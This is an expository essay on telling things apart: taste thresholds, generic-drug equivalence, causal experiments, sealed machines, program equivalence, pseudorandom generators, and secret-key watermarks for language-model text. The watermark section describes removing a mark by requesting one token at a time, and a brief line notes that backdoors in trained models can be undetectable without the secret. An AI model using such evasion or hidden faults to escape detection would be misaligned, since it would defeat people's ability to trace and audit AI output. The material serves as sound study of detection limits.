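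She is then indifferent whenever the two numbers differ by no more than δ. If her threshold is half a cube and the cups are numbered from 0 to 400, cup 50 matches both cup 0 and cup 100. But cup 100 has a whole cube more than cup 0, and she can taste that difference. So there is no good way to decide whether cup 50 belongs in a class with cup 0 or with cup 100.

A café owner could sort the cups into classes by labelling each with its sugar content, rounded to the nearest half cube. All cups with the same label would then count as matching. But cups with 1.24 and 1.26 cubes, which nobody can tell apart, would get different labels, while cups with 1.26 and 1.74 would get the same one. Moving the boundaries would only create the same problem for other cups.

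The taster can detect smaller differences by comparing each cup with the others. She cannot taste any difference between cups 0 and 1, but she can discover that they differ by comparing each with cup 51, which matches cup 1 but not cup 0. If we call two cups "the same" only when they match exactly the same cups, then once again two cups that are each the same as a third are the same as each other. With a perfectly sharp threshold, this method distinguishes all 401 cups.

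Real tasters do not have such sharp thresholds. A person may notice a difference on one sip and miss it on the next, and her judgements can contain information even when she feels she is guessing. If she picked the sweeter of two neighbouring cups 51% of the time, about 20,000 tastings would give an 80% chance of detecting that she does better than chance, just as with the coin. In that case, "no noticeable difference" is a null result from a test with very little power, so 400 such results in a row do not add up to "no difference".

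Generic drugs raise the same problem with higher stakes. Suppose generic B delivers 88% as much of the active substance as the brand, and generic C delivers 114%. Large enough studies would show that each is equivalent to the brand. But C delivers about 130% as much as B (114/88), which is outside the permitted range. *Dissolution Studies of Generic Medications* points out that people assume two generics are equivalent to each other when each is equivalent to the brand, although nobody has shown this and it is not always true.

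A chain of comparisons can drift even further. A company may adjust its formulation several times during development and compare each version with the one before. A generic manufacturer then compares its own product with the version on sale. *The transitivity of bioequivalence testing* (1996) considers chains of up to six steps. If each new version delivered 90% as much of the drug as the one before, the third would deliver 73% as much as the original and the sixth only 53%. Real changes usually go in both directions and partly cancel, but six changes of that size in random directions would still typically leave the last version at about 77% or 129% of the original, just outside the range.

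Testing all the generics against each other would solve the problem, but twenty generics make 190 pairs. *Assessment of the interchangeability between generics* calls direct comparisons impracticable, because manufacturers obtain licences at different times and often do not know what others are developing. It recommends indirect comparison. Researchers estimate the ratio of generic C to generic B by dividing C's ratio to the brand by B's. The result carries the uncertainty of both studies, so it is less precise than either.

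Suppose the estimates are 95% for B and 105% for C, and that each study has a margin of error of about 12%. Both generics pass comfortably, with intervals of roughly 84–107% and 93–118%. The estimated ratio of C to B is 111%, but its interval is about 93–131%, so the studies have not shown that B and C are equivalent. If each margin of error were 7%, the interval would be about 100–122%, and the studies would have shown equivalence. This fits the advice in a paper quoted in *Switching in theory & practice*, a discussion on a specialist statistics forum, that patients can switch between two generics if their ratios to the brand are close together, the drug's absorption varies little from dose to dose, and both studies were fairly large.

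In practice, switching between generics may carry little danger for most drugs. Regulators expect few problems, and absorption also varies when a patient takes the same product twice. But *Adjusted indirect comparisons between generics* explains that whether a doctor may prescribe a generic is a different question from whether a patient who is doing well on one generic may change to another. A comparison with the brand answers the first question, but the second requires a comparison between the two generics. Calling both "the same as the brand" makes it look as if someone has already made that comparison.

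A narrower margin can restore the guarantee. If every generic's true ratio to the brand lies between about 89% and 112%, any two of them are within 80–125% of each other. Narrower margins need larger studies, since halving a margin requires roughly four times as many volunteers. The European range of 90–111% for the riskier drugs is already narrow enough, because the ratio between any two generics within it must lie between about 81% and 123%. But regulators adopted that range because they thought 80–125% was too wide for those drugs, so two generics that are acceptably close to the brand may still not be acceptably close to each other.

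## Watching a machine, acting on it and opening it

Someone who tosses a coin often enough will detect even a slight bias. But an examiner could watch some objects forever, without misreading anything, and still miss a difference she would find as soon as she interfered with them or looked inside.

### Two lamps

Imagine a sealed box with a red lamp and a green lamp. At the start of every minute, both lamps switch on or off at the same instant. Someone who has watched the box for years knows how often each combination occurs:

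| | Green on | Green off |
|---|---|---|
| **Red on** | 40% | 10% |
| **Red off** | 20% | 30% |

The lamps are clearly connected, since green is on in 80% of the minutes when red is on and in only 40% of the others. The red lamp might affect the green one, with red coming on at random half the time and green coming on with probability 0.8 if red is on and 0.4 if it is off. Or the green lamp might affect the red one, with green coming on 60% of the time and red coming on with probability 2/3 if green is on and 1/4 if it is off. Both wirings produce exactly the table above. For example, both lamps are on with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 under the first wiring and 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 under the second. A hidden timer that controls both lamps could produce the same table too.

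The total variation distance between what these boxes display is zero, so even a billion minutes of watching would leave the examiner guessing.

Now suppose she connects a battery to the red lamp and keeps it lit. This is an *intervention*, which *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) defines as fixing a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. If red affects green, green will still respond to red and will be on 80% of the time. If green affects red, the battery overrides that influence, and green will be on 60% of the time, as before.

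| Wiring | Green on while she keeps red lit | Red on while she keeps green lit |
|---|---|---|
| Red affects green | 80% | 50% |
| Green affects red | 60% | 67% |
| A hidden timer controls both | 60% | 50% |

With a 5% false alarm rate, about 40 minutes with the battery on the red lamp would give her an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 60%. To tell all three wirings apart, she also has to try the battery on the green lamp.

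The lamps are a typical case. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, observation alone leaves some questions about interventions unanswered. When an experiment would be unethical or too expensive, researchers can sometimes calculate its result from observations, but only by assuming something about which variables affect which.

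Interventions can miss causal connections too. Suppose that red comes on half the time, and that each minute a device inside the box tosses a fair coin. Green comes on if red is on and the coin lands tails, or if red is off and it lands heads. Each minute, whether green comes on depends on red, but green is on half the time whatever the examiner does to red. *Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical theories* (2021) concludes more generally that a changed distribution is enough to show that one thing causes another, but that there can be causation without such a change. The results here would be the same as for two unconnected lamps. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) points out that such results fit every causal structure, even those that other results could distinguish.

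An examiner who could also control the coin would find the connection. In *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, the philosopher Frederick Eberhardt (2013) constructs a more elaborate example with three visible variables, x, y and z. Two models agree in every possible experiment on these three, but x acts directly on z in only one of them. The difference appears when an experimenter also sets two hidden variables. Eberhardt concludes that experiments, including randomised trials, cannot provide a gold standard for finding causes without assumptions about the causal structure. His example shows that "every experiment" has to mean every experiment on the variables the experimenter has access to. It does not make experiments less useful for the boxes with the timer and the two simple wirings.

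### Experiments on a sealed machine

None of this requires chance. In 1956 Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, studied what people can learn about a sealed machine by pressing its buttons and recording its responses. His machines have a limited number of internal *states*. The current state and the button pressed completely determine the response and the next state.

One problem is that pressing a button changes the machine. Take a machine with three states, two buttons and a lamp, which goes to state 1 after any press:

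| State before the press | Button x | Button y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lamp lights | Dark |
| 2 | Dark | Dark |
| 3 | Dark | Lamp lights |

For each pair of states, there is a button that distinguishes them. But suppose the machine starts in state 2 and the examiner, who does not know this, presses x. The lamp stays dark, so she knows the machine was in state 2 or state 3. Pressing y would have distinguished these two, but the machine is now in state 1 and no further test can show where it started. If she had started with y, she would have been unable to decide between states 1 and 2. Moore proved that such machines exist and compared the result to the uncertainty principle in physics. A colour test and a density test can be combined because neither alters the sample. Pressing a button can change the machine's state, so the examiner would need two copies of the machine in the same state, one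 for each button.

Moore also showed that no finite experiment can establish that a sealed machine is of a particular kind, even if the examiner has as many copies as she wants, all starting in the same state. Suppose the longest sequence she tries is 1,000 presses. Somebody could build a machine that works like hers but also counts presses and responds differently on press 1,001. It would have produced the same results in her experiment. The same construction works for any finite experiment.

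Such a rival need not be likely. An examiner may reasonably think that nobody would put a counter in a doorbell. But trial versions of software do stop working after 30 days, and a combination lock is designed to respond in the same way to almost every combination people try.

The situation changes if the examiner knows that the machine has at most n states. Moore proved that if any sequence of presses can separate two of its states, then some sequence of at most n − 1 presses can. The reasoning uses refinement:

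1. Put two states in the same class if they give the same response to every single press. If all the states fall into one class, no sequence will ever separate any of them. Otherwise there are at least two classes.
2. Now compare the responses to every sequence of two presses, then three, and so on. Each extra press either splits a class or leaves the partition as it was.
3. If an extra press splits nothing, no later press will. Any button then takes states in the same class to states that are also in the same class, so they go on responding alike.
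4. There are at most n classes. Getting from two classes to n takes at most n − 2 further presses, which makes n − 1 in all.

To compare two machines, we can treat their states as belonging to one larger machine. Consider a lock with ten keys whose lamp lights after a five-digit code, and a dummy with the same keys and a lamp that never lights. The lock needs five states to track how many correct digits someone has entered, and the dummy needs one, so the bound is 6 − 1 = 5 presses, the length of the code. But the examiner still doesn't know which five keys to press, and she might have to try all 100,000 codes.

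### Finite test suites

Engineers often face a version of this problem when they have a complete design and want to know whether a sealed device behaves as the design requires. In the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently showed how to write a finite list of tests that determines this, provided the device has no more than a stated number of states, m. Such a list is *m-complete*, which *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) defines to mean that every machine with at most m states that behaves differently from the design fails at least one test on the list.

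A turnstile illustrates the method. The design has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks the turnstile, and a second coin has no further effect. Pushing the bar does nothing if the turnstile is locked. If it is unlocked, the bar turns and the turnstile locks again. Each test has three parts:

- a sequence that takes the design to one of its states (here, doing nothing or inserting a coin);
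- any sequence of up to k + 1 actions, where k is the number of extra states the device might have;
- a sequence that reveals which state the design is in (here, a push).

*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) writes this as P · I^(≤k+1) · W, with one symbol for each part. If the device has no extra states, k is 0, and after removing repetitions we have five tests:

| Test | What the bar should do |
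|---|---|
| Push | Stay |
| Push, push | Stay, stay |
| Coin, push | Turn |
| Coin, coin, push | Turn |
| Coin, push, push | Turn, stay |

Any two-state device that passes all five tests, starting from the same position each time, will always behave as designed. But a device that registers a second coin and lets two people through has three states, and it also passes every test in the table. The test "coin, coin, push, push" would expose it, but that test is on the list only if the engineer allows for an extra state.

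For the turnstile, the number of different tests is 3 × 2^(k+1) − 1:

| Extra states allowed for | Tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 6,143 |
| 20 | 6,291,455 |
| 30 | 6,442,450,943 |

An engineer whose device passes the five tests can say that it matches the design, provided it has at most two states. The tests give her no reason to believe that it does, because the device that remembers two coins would have produced the same results. She needs other evidence, such as the manufacturer's drawings or a mechanism too simple to remember anything else. This assumption rules out infinitely many machines, and the tests rule out only some of the rest.

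*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) calls the interest in m-complete tests "somewhat surprising" because there is typically no sensible way to limit a sealed device to a small number of states. A 32-bit counter alone has more than four billion. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that even with a correct bound on the number of states, these methods can miss faults in some kinds of system unless engineers change how the tests identify states.

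### Two vending machines

The turnstile's response depends only on what people have done to it. Other machines can respond to the same treatment in different ways, and for those machines the kinds of test the examiner may use matter a great deal.

Suppose two vending machines sell tea and coffee. In the first, a coin activates both buttons and the customer chooses. In the second, the coin sets a hidden switch to either tea or coffee, and only that button works. Both machines allow the same sequences of actions: a coin, a coin followed by tea, and a coin followed by coffee. Someone with a complete list of past actions at each machine might see no difference, but a customer who wants tea would soon notice that the second machine's tea button sometimes doesn't work after a coin is inserted.

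In *Testing Equivalences for Processes*, De Nicola and Hennessy (1984) treat a test as a second process that interacts with the machine and may report success. If the machine can respond in several ways, the same test can have several possible runs. A machine *may* pass a test if at least one possible run succeeds, and it *must* pass if every possible run succeeds. A run that gets stuck or continues forever without success counts as a failure.

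Suppose a test inserts a coin, presses tea, and reports success if tea comes out. The machine that leaves the choice to the customer always passes. The machine with the hidden switch can pass, but it fails when the switch is set to coffee. Testing what a machine *must* do therefore separates the two, but testing what it *may* do cannot. *Fair Testing* explains that the results of *may* tests depend only on which sequences of actions are possible, and these are the same for both machines.

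"Must pass" is a claim about every possible run, so an examiner who can only buy drinks cannot prove it. If the hidden switch is equally likely to go either way, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting tea ten times in a row. If it goes to coffee once in a million coins, she will almost certainly never find out. But a single failure proves that the machine is not one that must pass.

Rob van Glabbeek, in *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I*, compares many such definitions of "behaves the same" by imagining the equipment an examiner would need for each. The simplest is a display that names the current action. If the machine stops, the last name stays on the display, so she cannot tell a stopped machine from one that is still busy. A better display goes blank when the machine stops. The next improvement is a set of switches, with which she can block some actions and record which of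 the others the machine fails to perform.

These improvements matter for different pairs of machines. The table also includes a machine that sells only tea and always delivers it, and another that sometimes takes the coin and then stops.

| What the examiner has | Reliable tea machine and one that sometimes stops | Customer's choice and hidden switch |
|---|---|---|
| Display of actions | No difference | No difference |
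| Display that goes blank when the machine stops | Difference | No difference |
| The same display, and switches to block actions | Difference | Difference |

With the better display alone, the examiner sees both tea-and-coffee machines accept a coin, deliver a drink and stop. When she blocks coffee, the machine with the hidden switch sometimes stops right after accepting the coin, but the other never does. Van Glabbeek distinguishes a very similar pair of processes this way.

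For a simple class of processes, he finds fifteen different definitions of sameness and orders them by how finely they distinguish processes. The coarsest treats two processes as the same if they can perform the same sequences of actions. Some of the finer definitions correspond to an examiner who can copy the machine in the middle of a run and treat the copies differently. Some definitions cannot be ranked against each other, because each separates a pair of processes that the other treats as the same. So two examiners may differ without either being more powerful.

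The definitions in van Glabbeek's spectrum agree for machines like the turnstile, whose past actions determine their state. They can differ only when a machine can end up in different states after the same sequence of actions. Van Glabbeek thinks the suitable definition depends on where people will use the system and what they care about, so he does not think theorists should look for a "true" one. For example, the difference between the two vending machines may matter to a customer who wants tea but not to an accountant who only records sales.

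### Opening the machine

Someone who opens the second vending machine can find the hidden switch without buying a drink. Looking inside can also replace more tests than anyone could run. Random divisions would hardly ever have revealed the Pentium processor's fault, but an engineer with the design could have found it by checking a table that was missing five of its 1,066 entries. Opening a device may also reveal the maximum number of states it can have, which the turnstile tests require.

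Reading a program can even establish that it agrees with another in infinitely many cases. Suppose one program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Testing could only ever cover some values of n, but a short proof covers them all:

1. For n = 0, both programs give 0.
2. Suppose they agree for some n, so that the first program's total is n(n + 1)/2. For the next number, it adds n + 1. The new total is n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is also what the second program gives.
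3. So they agree for 0, therefore for 1, therefore for 2, and so on without end.

The programs are not exactly alike, since the first takes longer as n grows, but they always give the same answer.

This proof also relies on the assumption that the computer can handle numbers of any size. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, and start again from zero when a result reaches 2³², or 4,294,967,296. With that limit, the two programs agree for every n up to 65,535. At 65,536 the first still gives the correct sum, 2,147,516,416. But the second gives 32,768, because it multiplies 65,536 by 65,537 before dividing by two, and the product exceeds the limit.

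The examiner's tools for looking inside a machine can also miss things. Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that an instrument for reading the internal workings of an AI system cannot prove something is absent if it gives the same reading whether or not the thing is there.

Even an examiner who can read every line of two programs has no general procedure for deciding whether they behave alike. This follows from a theorem that the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns questions about what a program computes, as opposed to how someone wrote it. If the answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, then no procedure can give the right answer for every program. The argument for the case of two programs is short:

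1. Take any program P and any input w.
2. Write a program Q that accepts any number, ignores it, runs P on w, and prints 0 if P finishes.
3. Write a program Z that accepts any number and immediately prints 0.
4. If P finishes on w, then Q and Z give the same output for every number. If P runs for ever, Q never prints anything, so the two differ.
5. A procedure that could always decide whether two programs behave alike could therefore decide whether any program finishes on any input.

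Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can predict, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. If one existed, somebody could write a new program that reads a program's text, uses the procedure to predict whether that program will finish when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the new program would finish if and only if it did not finish.

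It can be very hard to tell whether two very short programs behave alike. One might check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, while the other runs for ever. They behave alike if and only if no such number exists, which Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742. Mathematicians spent centuries trying to prove him right, and the complete text of both programs would not have helped them.

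Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that correctly decides, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same. Particular pairs can still be proved the same, and the proof is easy for the programs that add up whole numbers. A procedure that sometimes returns "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer. Chip designers use software to prove that a redesigned circuit gives the same outputs as the old one.

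A procedure can always determine whether two machines with finitely many states are equivalent. Given the state diagrams of two turnstiles, a computer can refine the classes of states as Moore did until no class splits further, then check whether the two starting states are in the same class. *Testing Equivalence as a Bisimulation Equivalence* shows how to use a similar algorithm to check whether De Nicola and Hennessy's relations hold between finite-state systems, so a computer with both diagrams can also tell the two vending machines apart.

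Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem does not apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, which makes them finite-state machines. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits. A procedure that checks them one by one would eventually give the right answer, but it would take too long to be practical. What an examiner can learn from an open machine therefore also depends on how much she can compute.

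## Differences that no feasible computation finds

In the 1960s and 1970s, many scientists who needed random numbers for a simulation got them from RANDU, a short program for IBM's mainframe computers. It took a whole number I, multiplied it by 65,539 and kept the remainder after division by 2³¹:

next I = 65,539 × I (mod 2³¹).

It then divided each result by 2³¹ to get a number between 0 and 1. The starting value, or *seed*, determined the whole sequence, but the numbers looked random. Young (2013) notes in *Randu* that they do well on a simple test. Their average is close to 1/2, the average of their squares is close to 1/3, and so on, as they should be.

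A better test exposes them. If three successive numbers x, y and z are the coordinates of a point in a cube, random points should fill the cube evenly, but RANDU's points all lie on 15 parallel planes. Young derives this from the multiplier:

1. 65,539 is 2¹⁶ + 3, so the second whole number is (2¹⁶ + 3) times the first, and the third is (2¹⁶ + 3)² times the first. Multiples of 2³¹ drop out at each step.
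2. (2¹⁶ + 3)² = 2³² + 6 × 2¹⁶ + 9. The term 2³² drops out too, because it is a multiple of 2³¹.
3. The rest equals 6 × (2¹⁶ + 3) − 9. So the third number is 6 times the second minus 9 times the first, give or take a multiple of 2³¹.
4. Dividing by 2³¹ shows that 9x − 6y + z is always a whole number.

Since x, y and z lie between 0 and 1, that whole number must be between −5 and 9, and each of the 15 possible values defines a plane.

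The same equation makes RANDU predictable. Young's example begins 0.58781, 0.52555, 0.86299. The first number alone, rounded to five places, is little help in predicting the second, because multiplying by 65,539 turns a rounding error of 0.000005 into one of 0.33. But someone who has seen the first two numbers can calculate 6 × 0.52555 − 9 × 0.58781 = −2.13699 and add 3 to bring the result between 0 and 1. This predicts 0.86301 for the third number, which is actually 0.86299.

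An examiner who had not thought to look for planes could still find the fault in RANDU. Young suggests dividing the cube into small cells and marking each cell that a point lands in. With a million cells and ten million random points, only about 45 cells should remain empty. RANDU's planes don't pass through 85% of the cells, so those cells stay empty however long the program runs.

Marsaglia (1968), in *Random Numbers Fall Mainly in the Planes*, proved that every generator of this type has the same defect to some degree. He compared the points to "the atoms in a perfect crystal at absolute zero". Scores of papers had reported favourably on such generators, and he worried that the generators might have been spoiling simulations for twenty years without anyone noticing. The defect is less severe in some than in others, however. His theorem allows the triples from a generator with RANDU's modulus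 to fall on as many as 2,344 planes, and Young gets reasonable results just by changing the multiplier from 65,539 to 16,807.

Later generators pass harder tests. The Mersenne Twister is the default generator in Python and many other programming languages. *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity* reports that it passes the well-known Diehard tests and the ten tests in Small Crush, but fails the larger sets Crush and Big Crush, which contain about a hundred tests each. *Secure image exchange over cloud networks with neural key exchange protocol* warns that an attacker who sees enough of the generator's output may be able to reconstruct its internal state and predict what comes next.

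### A test that nobody has time to run

No generator can pass every possible test. Suppose a generator stretches a random seed of 128 bits (zeros and ones) into a string of 256 bits. There are 2¹²⁸ seeds, so it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ strings of that length. An examiner with unlimited time could run the generator on every seed, list the results, and call a string "generated" if it is on the list and "random" otherwise.

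She would recognise every generated string. She would be wrong about a truly random string only if it was on the list, which has probability at most 2¹²⁸/2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸. The total variation distance between the two sources is therefore at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸, almost the maximum.

But a computer that tried a billion billion seeds a second would take about 11 trillion years to finish the list. After a thousand years it would have tried one seed in 11 billion. Cryptographers believe that no other method does much better against well-designed generators. Still, a simple procedure would always finish given enough time, unlike with the questions Rice's theorem covers, which no procedure can always answer.

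To describe this situation, computer scientists limit the tests they consider. Suppose a test D reads a string from source X or source Y and either accepts or rejects it. Its *advantage* is

|Pr[D accepts a string from X] − Pr[D accepts a string from Y]|.

If the advantage is 0, D doesn't help guess which source produced a string. The total variation distance is the largest advantage any test could have. Two sources are *computationally indistinguishable* if every *efficient* test has at most a *negligible* advantage. A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient program that stretches a random seed into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from a random one.

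The words "efficient" and "negligible" refer to a number λ that the designer can increase, such as the length of the seed:

- A test is efficient if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed polynomial in λ, such as λ³. It may toss coins along the way.
- A quantity is negligible if, as λ grows, it eventually falls below 1/λ, 1/λ², 1/λ³ and every other fraction of that kind. For example, 2⁻λ is negligible but 1/λ¹⁰ is not.

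Detecting an advantage of d takes on the order of 1/d² observations, as with the biased coin. Under the two definitions, an efficient examiner can therefore detect an advantage of 1/λ¹⁰, which takes about λ²⁰ observations, but not a negligible advantage, which takes more observations than any efficient examiner can make.

With the pseudorandom generator, a single string almost certainly contains enough information to show whether the generator produced it, and the examiner lacks only the time to work this out. In the earlier cases, the observer lacked information. The total variation distance between the two lamps' displays was zero, so no amount of thought could reveal the wiring, and someone with a nearly fair coin needed more tosses.

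The definition is an idealisation. It counts a test that takes λ¹⁰⁰ steps as efficient, although nobody could run it even for λ = 10. It also describes what happens as λ grows without limit, so it does not strictly apply to a single generator with a 128-bit seed. For such a generator, engineers instead estimate how many steps the best known attack would take.

### Predicting the next bit

There are infinitely many efficient tests, so nobody can check a generator against them one by one. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved that it is enough to consider next-bit prediction. If no efficient procedure can predict each next bit of the generator's output from the bits before it with a probability more than negligibly above one half, the generator passes every efficient test.

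The proof supposes that some efficient test D does have an advantage, ε, and turns it into a predictor:

1. Let the strings have n bits. Imagine a row of n + 1 sources. The first produces only coin tosses. In the next, the first bit comes from the generator and the rest are coin tosses. Each later source takes one more bit from the generator, until the last source is the generator itself.
2. Between the first source and the last, the probability that D accepts changes by ε. Suppose it rises. There are n steps, so at least one of them accounts for a rise of ε/n or more.
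3. The two sources on either side of that step differ in a single bit, say bit i. It is a coin toss in one and comes from the generator in the other.
4. To predict bit i from the bits before it, toss a coin to get a provisional guess, fill in the remaining bits with more coin tosses, and run D on the result. If D accepts, keep the guess. If D rejects, switch to the opposite guess.
5. D accepts more often when the guess is right, and the prediction turns out to be correct with probability at least ½ + ε/n.

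For a string of n = 256 bits and a test with an advantage of ε = 0.1, the predictor guesses the bit at some position correctly at least 50.04% of the time. About 13 million trials would reveal this edge over chance. If ε is not negligible, neither is ε/n, so a generator with unpredictable bits passes every efficient test.

In the coffee example, 400 differences that nobody could taste added up to one that anyone could. Yao's argument also adds up small differences, but the sum of n negligible differences is still negligible as long as n is at most a polynomial in λ. So, unlike matching by taste, computational indistinguishability carries over from pair to pair along any chain of polynomial length.

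### What the belief rests on

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. A proof would settle whether P equals NP, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient procedure can answer, and NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where an efficient procedure can check the evidence for a "yes". Whether a generator could have produced a given string is a question in NP, because anyone who has the seed can run the generator and compare its output with the string. If P equalled NP, an efficient procedure could answer that question without the seed, so no generator would be pseudorandom.

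Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but even a proof of that might not show that pseudorandom generators exist. A problem in NP could be hard in a few cases and easy in nearly all the others, and a generator needs a problem that is hard for almost every seed. Cryptographers therefore make the stronger assumption that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers appears to be one, since nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Johan Håstad and three colleagues showed in 1999 how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function.

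The evidence for "no efficient test can tell these apart" is thus also a null result. People have looked for fast ways to factor large numbers and have not found one. For some generators, mathematicians have proved that any efficient test that exposed the generator would also provide an efficient way to factor. Every failed attempt at factoring is therefore evidence for the generator, even if the people who made it had never heard of the generator, which makes the evidence much better than it was for RANDU. But it is hard to say how likely these attempts were to find a fast method if one exists. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor found one for quantum computers, so an examiner with a large enough quantum computer could expose a generator that relies on factoring.

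### Text with a secret mark

An examiner with a secret key may need little computing power to tell two things apart. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) shows this with a way of marking text from a language model. A language model writes by repeatedly assigning probabilities to the possible next words, or pieces of words, and drawing one at random. Some earlier watermarks made the model favour a secret half of its vocabulary, which changes how often words occur. Christ and her colleagues wanted a mark that only someone with the key could detect.

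They treat the text as a string of bits. Suppose the model gives the next bit a probability p of being 1. The marked version takes a secret number u, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and writes 1 if u ≤ p and 0 otherwise. The chance of a 1 is still p, so a reader who does not know u sees exactly the right probabilities. Someone who knows the secret numbers can score each bit, with ln(1/u) for a 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for a 0. Here are three bits from a model that gives 0 and 1 equal chances, and three bits that somebody wrote without the key:

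| Secret number | Marked bit | Score | Unrelated bit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.61 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Total | | 3.73 | | 1.50 |

Unrelated text scores 1 per bit on average. Marked text averages 1 + ln 2 × H, where H is the bit's entropy, which measures how uncertain it was. When both values are equally likely, H is 1, so the average is 1.69. If p is 0.9, the average is 1.33, and if the model is certain of the next bit, the average is 1, the same as for unrelated text. A thousand evenly balanced bits would score about 1,693 if marked and 1,000 if not, with a standard deviation of only about 32 for the unmarked text.

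If the model used a fresh list of secret numbers for each reply, no examiner without the list could detect the mark, however much she computed. But the checker would need every list. If the model reused one list, it would give the same reply whenever someone repeated a question, which would look suspicious. Christ and colleagues avoid both problems by generating the start of each reply with ordinary randomness. They then feed that opening and a short secret key into a *pseudorandom function*, which calculates numbers that no efficient examiner without the key can distinguish from random ones. Because the openings almost never repeat, the numbers almost never do either, and the checker can recalculate them from the text and the key.

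The proof that nobody can detect the mark without the key starts by replacing the secret numbers, which come from a pseudorandom function, with truly random ones. Marked and unmarked replies would then be practically impossible to tell apart. So any efficient test that could tell them apart with the original numbers would also distinguish the pseudorandom function from true randomness, which by assumption no efficient test can do. This holds even if the examiner can ask the model as many questions as she has time for and choose each one based on earlier answers.

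An examiner with unlimited time can detect a watermark without being given the key. She collects a moderate number of replies from each version, tries every possible key on both sets, and looks for a key that finds marks in only one of them. Christ and her colleagues prove that this works for any watermark that has a key of limited length and rarely flags unmarked text. The survey *SoK* (2024) therefore defines undetectability only for efficient examiners. Undetectability may also be possible under a different unproved assumption, since *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) constructs an undetectable mark from another problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

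A reader without the key can safely treat marked and unmarked text alike. If the marked text were worse in any way that an efficient procedure could measure, that procedure would be a test for the mark, and no efficient test works without the key. A teacher who has the key and wants to know who wrote an essay needs to treat them differently. As with the Servilius twins, the two sources differ no matter who looks at them, and someone with the key can see the difference.

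People can remove a mark they cannot detect. Suppose a user can make the model continue from any opening. She asks for one word, adds it to the opening, asks for the next, and so on. Each word is the first of a new reply, and its probabilities must be almost exactly those of the unmarked model, or she could detect the mark by repeating the request. So the text she assembles is unmarked. Christ and her colleagues calculated that, at 2023 prices, an 8,000-token reply from GPT-4 would have cost about $960 this way instead of $0.48.

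Hidden faults in trained models can have the same property, so that an examiner without the secret has no feasible way of finding them.

### When a prediction is good enough

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) apply these ideas to predictions about individuals. A program may give a cancer patient a 70% chance of living another five years, but whether she survives can't show that 70% was right. They therefore ask whether outcomes generated from the predictions can be told apart from real ones. An examiner sees a patient's file with either the actual outcome or an invented one, chosen at random with the predicted probability of survival. The program is *outcome indistinguishable* for a class of examiners if none of them can tell real outcomes from invented ones with an advantage of more than ε.

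A program can pass and still give every patient the wrong probability. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient examiner can tell from the files which are which. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival will then pass. Dwork and colleagues regard 50% as the best feasible account of these patients, which is reasonable for a doctor who has only the files. A new blood test that separated the two groups would show that the program had missed a difference that was there all along.

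Whether a program passes also depends on what the examiners may see. Dwork and her colleagues imagine a medical board with one of four levels of access:

- It sees files with outcomes, real or invented, but no predictions.
- It also sees the prediction for each patient in the sample.
- It may also ask the program for predictions about any other patients, real or imaginary.
- It may read the program's code.

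The second level can expose a program that passes at the first. Suppose every patient's real chance of survival is 50%, but the program gives half of them 90% and the other half 10%, following a rule too complicated for the board to work out from the files. About half the patients survive whether the outcomes are real or invented, so the board notices no difference without the predictions. With them, it can check how often the outcome the program rated more likely occurred. This happens 90% of the time for invented outcomes and 50% for real ones, an advantage of 0.4.

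Passing the stricter audits can require a much larger program. At the first two levels, however complicated the real causes of survival are, some program of size proportional to s/ε² will always pass, where s is the size of the board's tests. Halving ε roughly quadruples this size. If the board may ask q questions of its own, the size that Dwork and her colleagues can guarantee is s times q raised to a power that grows like 1/ε², so halving ε roughly quadruples the exponent. Under plausible but unproved assumptions, they show that passing the top two levels sometimes requires a program of more than moderate size. Some programs that satisfy a board with samples and predictions would therefore fail if the board could ask its own questions.

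American courts often use programs that score how risky a defendant is. Dwork and her colleagues argue that auditors should be able to query these programs, and they say their result gives the first scientific grounds for demanding this access. An auditor who has only past scores cannot find out what score a defendant would have received with the same record but a different address.

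## The Turing test as a test of indistinguishability

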